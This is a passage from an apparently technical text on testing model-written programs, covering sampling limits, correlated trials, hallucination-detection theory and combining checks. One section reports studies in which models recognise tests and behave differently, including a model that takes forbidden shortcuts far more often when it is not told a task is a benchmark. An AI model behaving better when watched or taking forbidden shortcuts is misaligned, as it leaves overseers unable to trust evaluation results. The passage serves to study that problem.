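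Sampling from the 111,111 lists of at most five digits gives a very different result, because about two-thirds of them contain a repeat. Three random lists therefore have a 97% chance of exposing the keep-one program. The program in Section 1 that adds a number, removes it and adds it again is wrong when a digit occurs three or five times, which happens in 7.6% of the lists. A 95% chance of catching it requires 38 random lists.

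Even this distribution almost never produces the empty list. A program that is wrong only on that list will pass 300 trials 99.7% of the time. If the tester's generator never produces an empty list, no number of trials will reveal the error. Yet every new user of an address book may start with an empty list. A sensible tester would check such special cases one by one and use random sampling for the rest, but someone has to think of those cases first.

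A tester who knows roughly how testing and use differ can adjust the limit. If no input is more than five times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in testing, so 300 clean trials support a limit of 5% instead of 1%. The limit can't be adjusted this way if some inputs occur in use but never in testing.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose an examiner words each of ten requests in 30 ways, which gives 300 trials. If the model either understands a request in all its wordings or misreads it in all of them, the 300 trials count as only ten, and ten clean results leave a possible failure rate of up to 26%.

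Finally, someone has to mark each output correctly. If the tests catch only 80% of the wrong outputs, 300 clean trials support an upper limit of 1.25% on the rate of wrong outputs. If whoever marks the outputs has misread the request in the same way as the model, a clean record is no evidence against that misreading.

### When a model behaves differently in tests

A sample also can't show how a model behaves in use if the model behaves differently during tests, and models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged records of tests and of real use. They rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

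Noticing a test can make a model behave better or worse. In tentative results from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden or unintended shortcut in 34% of its attempts at one task, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. If the model is more careful whenever it notices a test, more trials will only estimate the lower rate more precisely.

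In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. A model that guesses wrongly what a test is for may therefore look worse than it is.

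This problem arises when the tester samples the model itself, for instance to estimate how often it will misread future requests. Ordinary code that the model has already written does not have this problem, since the same function usually runs in the test and in use.

### Learning from correct and incorrect examples

The sampling limits depend on someone marking outputs as right or wrong, but users often supply only examples of what they want. A mathematical theory of hallucinations (false outputs from a language model) shows when correct examples are enough and when a checker also needs incorrect ones.

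In this theory, the correct statements form an unknown set, which is one of a known and possibly infinite list of candidate sets. The theory treats the model as the fixed set of statements it can produce. A detector receives correct statements one at a time, in any order, and every correct statement eventually appears. The detector can also check whether any given statement belongs to a candidate set or to the model's set. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether the model can produce anything false. It succeeds if its verdict is always right from some point on, even if it can never determine when it has reached that point.

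With correct examples alone, a detector can determine whether a model makes false statements exactly when a learner could work out the correct set from the same examples. If a learner can identify the correct set, the model's statements can be checked against it. Conversely, suppose a detector exists. The learner goes through a list of candidate sets and gives each one to the detector in place of the model. The detector eventually rejects any candidate that contains a false statement, and the examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a correct one. The learner picks the first candidate on the list that passes both tests, and this choice eventually settles on the correct set.

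Learning from correct examples alone is usually impossible in this setting. As *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) recounts, E. Mark Gold proved in the 1960s that it fails for essentially any interesting collection that includes an infinite set. Dana Angluin later showed that it is possible exactly when every candidate has a finite group of examples that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. Even the regular languages, the sets of texts that finite automata can recognise, fail this condition, according to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026).

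A request for customer numbers shows why. Suppose the user accepts either every positive whole number or only those up to some limit that the request doesn't mention. The model's program can produce any positive whole number. The user keeps giving 1 as an acceptable example. If the limit is 1, the program is wrong, so the detector must eventually report an error. Once it does, the user adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the detector reports an error again, then adds 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every number appears, so there is no limit and the program is right, but the detector, however it is designed, has reported an error infinitely many times.

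Incorrect examples remove the difficulty. Suppose the detector receives every possible statement, each labelled correct or incorrect, and reports an error as soon as it sees an incorrect one that the model can produce. Any such statement eventually appears, and if there are none, the detector never reports an error. This works for every list of candidates. In the example, a single message that 10,000 is too high shows that the program is wrong.

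If each input has exactly one right output, correct examples also show which outputs are wrong. If [1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,3,4], then [1,2,3,4] is wrong. Comparing a program with a complete stream of correct examples will therefore eventually reveal any wrong output. If the user would accept several outputs, a correct example may not show whether a different output is wrong. Suppose the user has approved [1,3,4] and the program returns [4,3,1]. The approval doesn't show whether the user would reject the new order or just hasn't mentioned it. The checker should then show the user [4,3,1] and ask whether it is acceptable, as TiCoder does with its proposed tests (Section 8).

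The theory assumes that the labels are always right, that the examples never run out and that the model never changes. It also does not specify how many examples are needed for a reliable verdict, and a detector that has not yet raised an alarm may still raise one later. In practice, the theory is useful for showing what kind of information a user should provide. For a request with several acceptable outputs, a few outputs that the user rejects can answer questions that no number of approved outputs could answer.

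### When several checks add up

A user can also combine checks. A second check helps to the extent that it catches misreadings the first one misses. Suppose 20% of programs follow a misreading, every check passes all the correct programs, and each check misses 30% of the misreadings. Out of 1,000 programs, one check would pass 800 correct ones and 60 that follow a misreading, so 7% of the passing programs would be wrong.

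If the checks miss misreadings independently, a second check misses 18 of the 60 and a third misses about 5 of those 18. But one misreading in ten might escape every check, perhaps because all the checks rely on the same mistaken idea of what the user wants. Each check would still miss 30% overall if it missed about 22% of the other misreadings.

| Checks that the program has passed | Chance of a misreading if the checks are independent | Chance of a misreading if one misreading in ten escapes every check |
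|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 2.4% |

With the shared blind spot, the first few checks help, but the chance of a misreading never falls below 2.4%, however many the user adds. A blind spot like this arises when one model writes the program, the tests and the formal specification from the same misreading. Comparing more programs from that model won't help either if they all share the misreading (Section 8).

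An example from the user and a machine-checked proof make a better pair, because they have different weaknesses. The example can reveal that the specification follows the wrong reading of the request, and a proof against the corrected specification covers the inputs that the example doesn't. Both may still miss something the specification leaves out (Section 9).

Extra checks, like extra tests (Section 6), can also reject correct programs, so a user should find out why a check failed before discarding the program.

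To find out whether checks tend to miss the same errors, a tester can write 100 programs with known misreadings of the specification and run every check on all of them. If three checks each miss 30 programs and are independent, about three programs should get past all of them. If 11 do, the checks probably share a weakness, which the tester can look for in those 11 programs. This doesn't cover misreadings the tester didn't think of, and the checks may be most likely to miss those.
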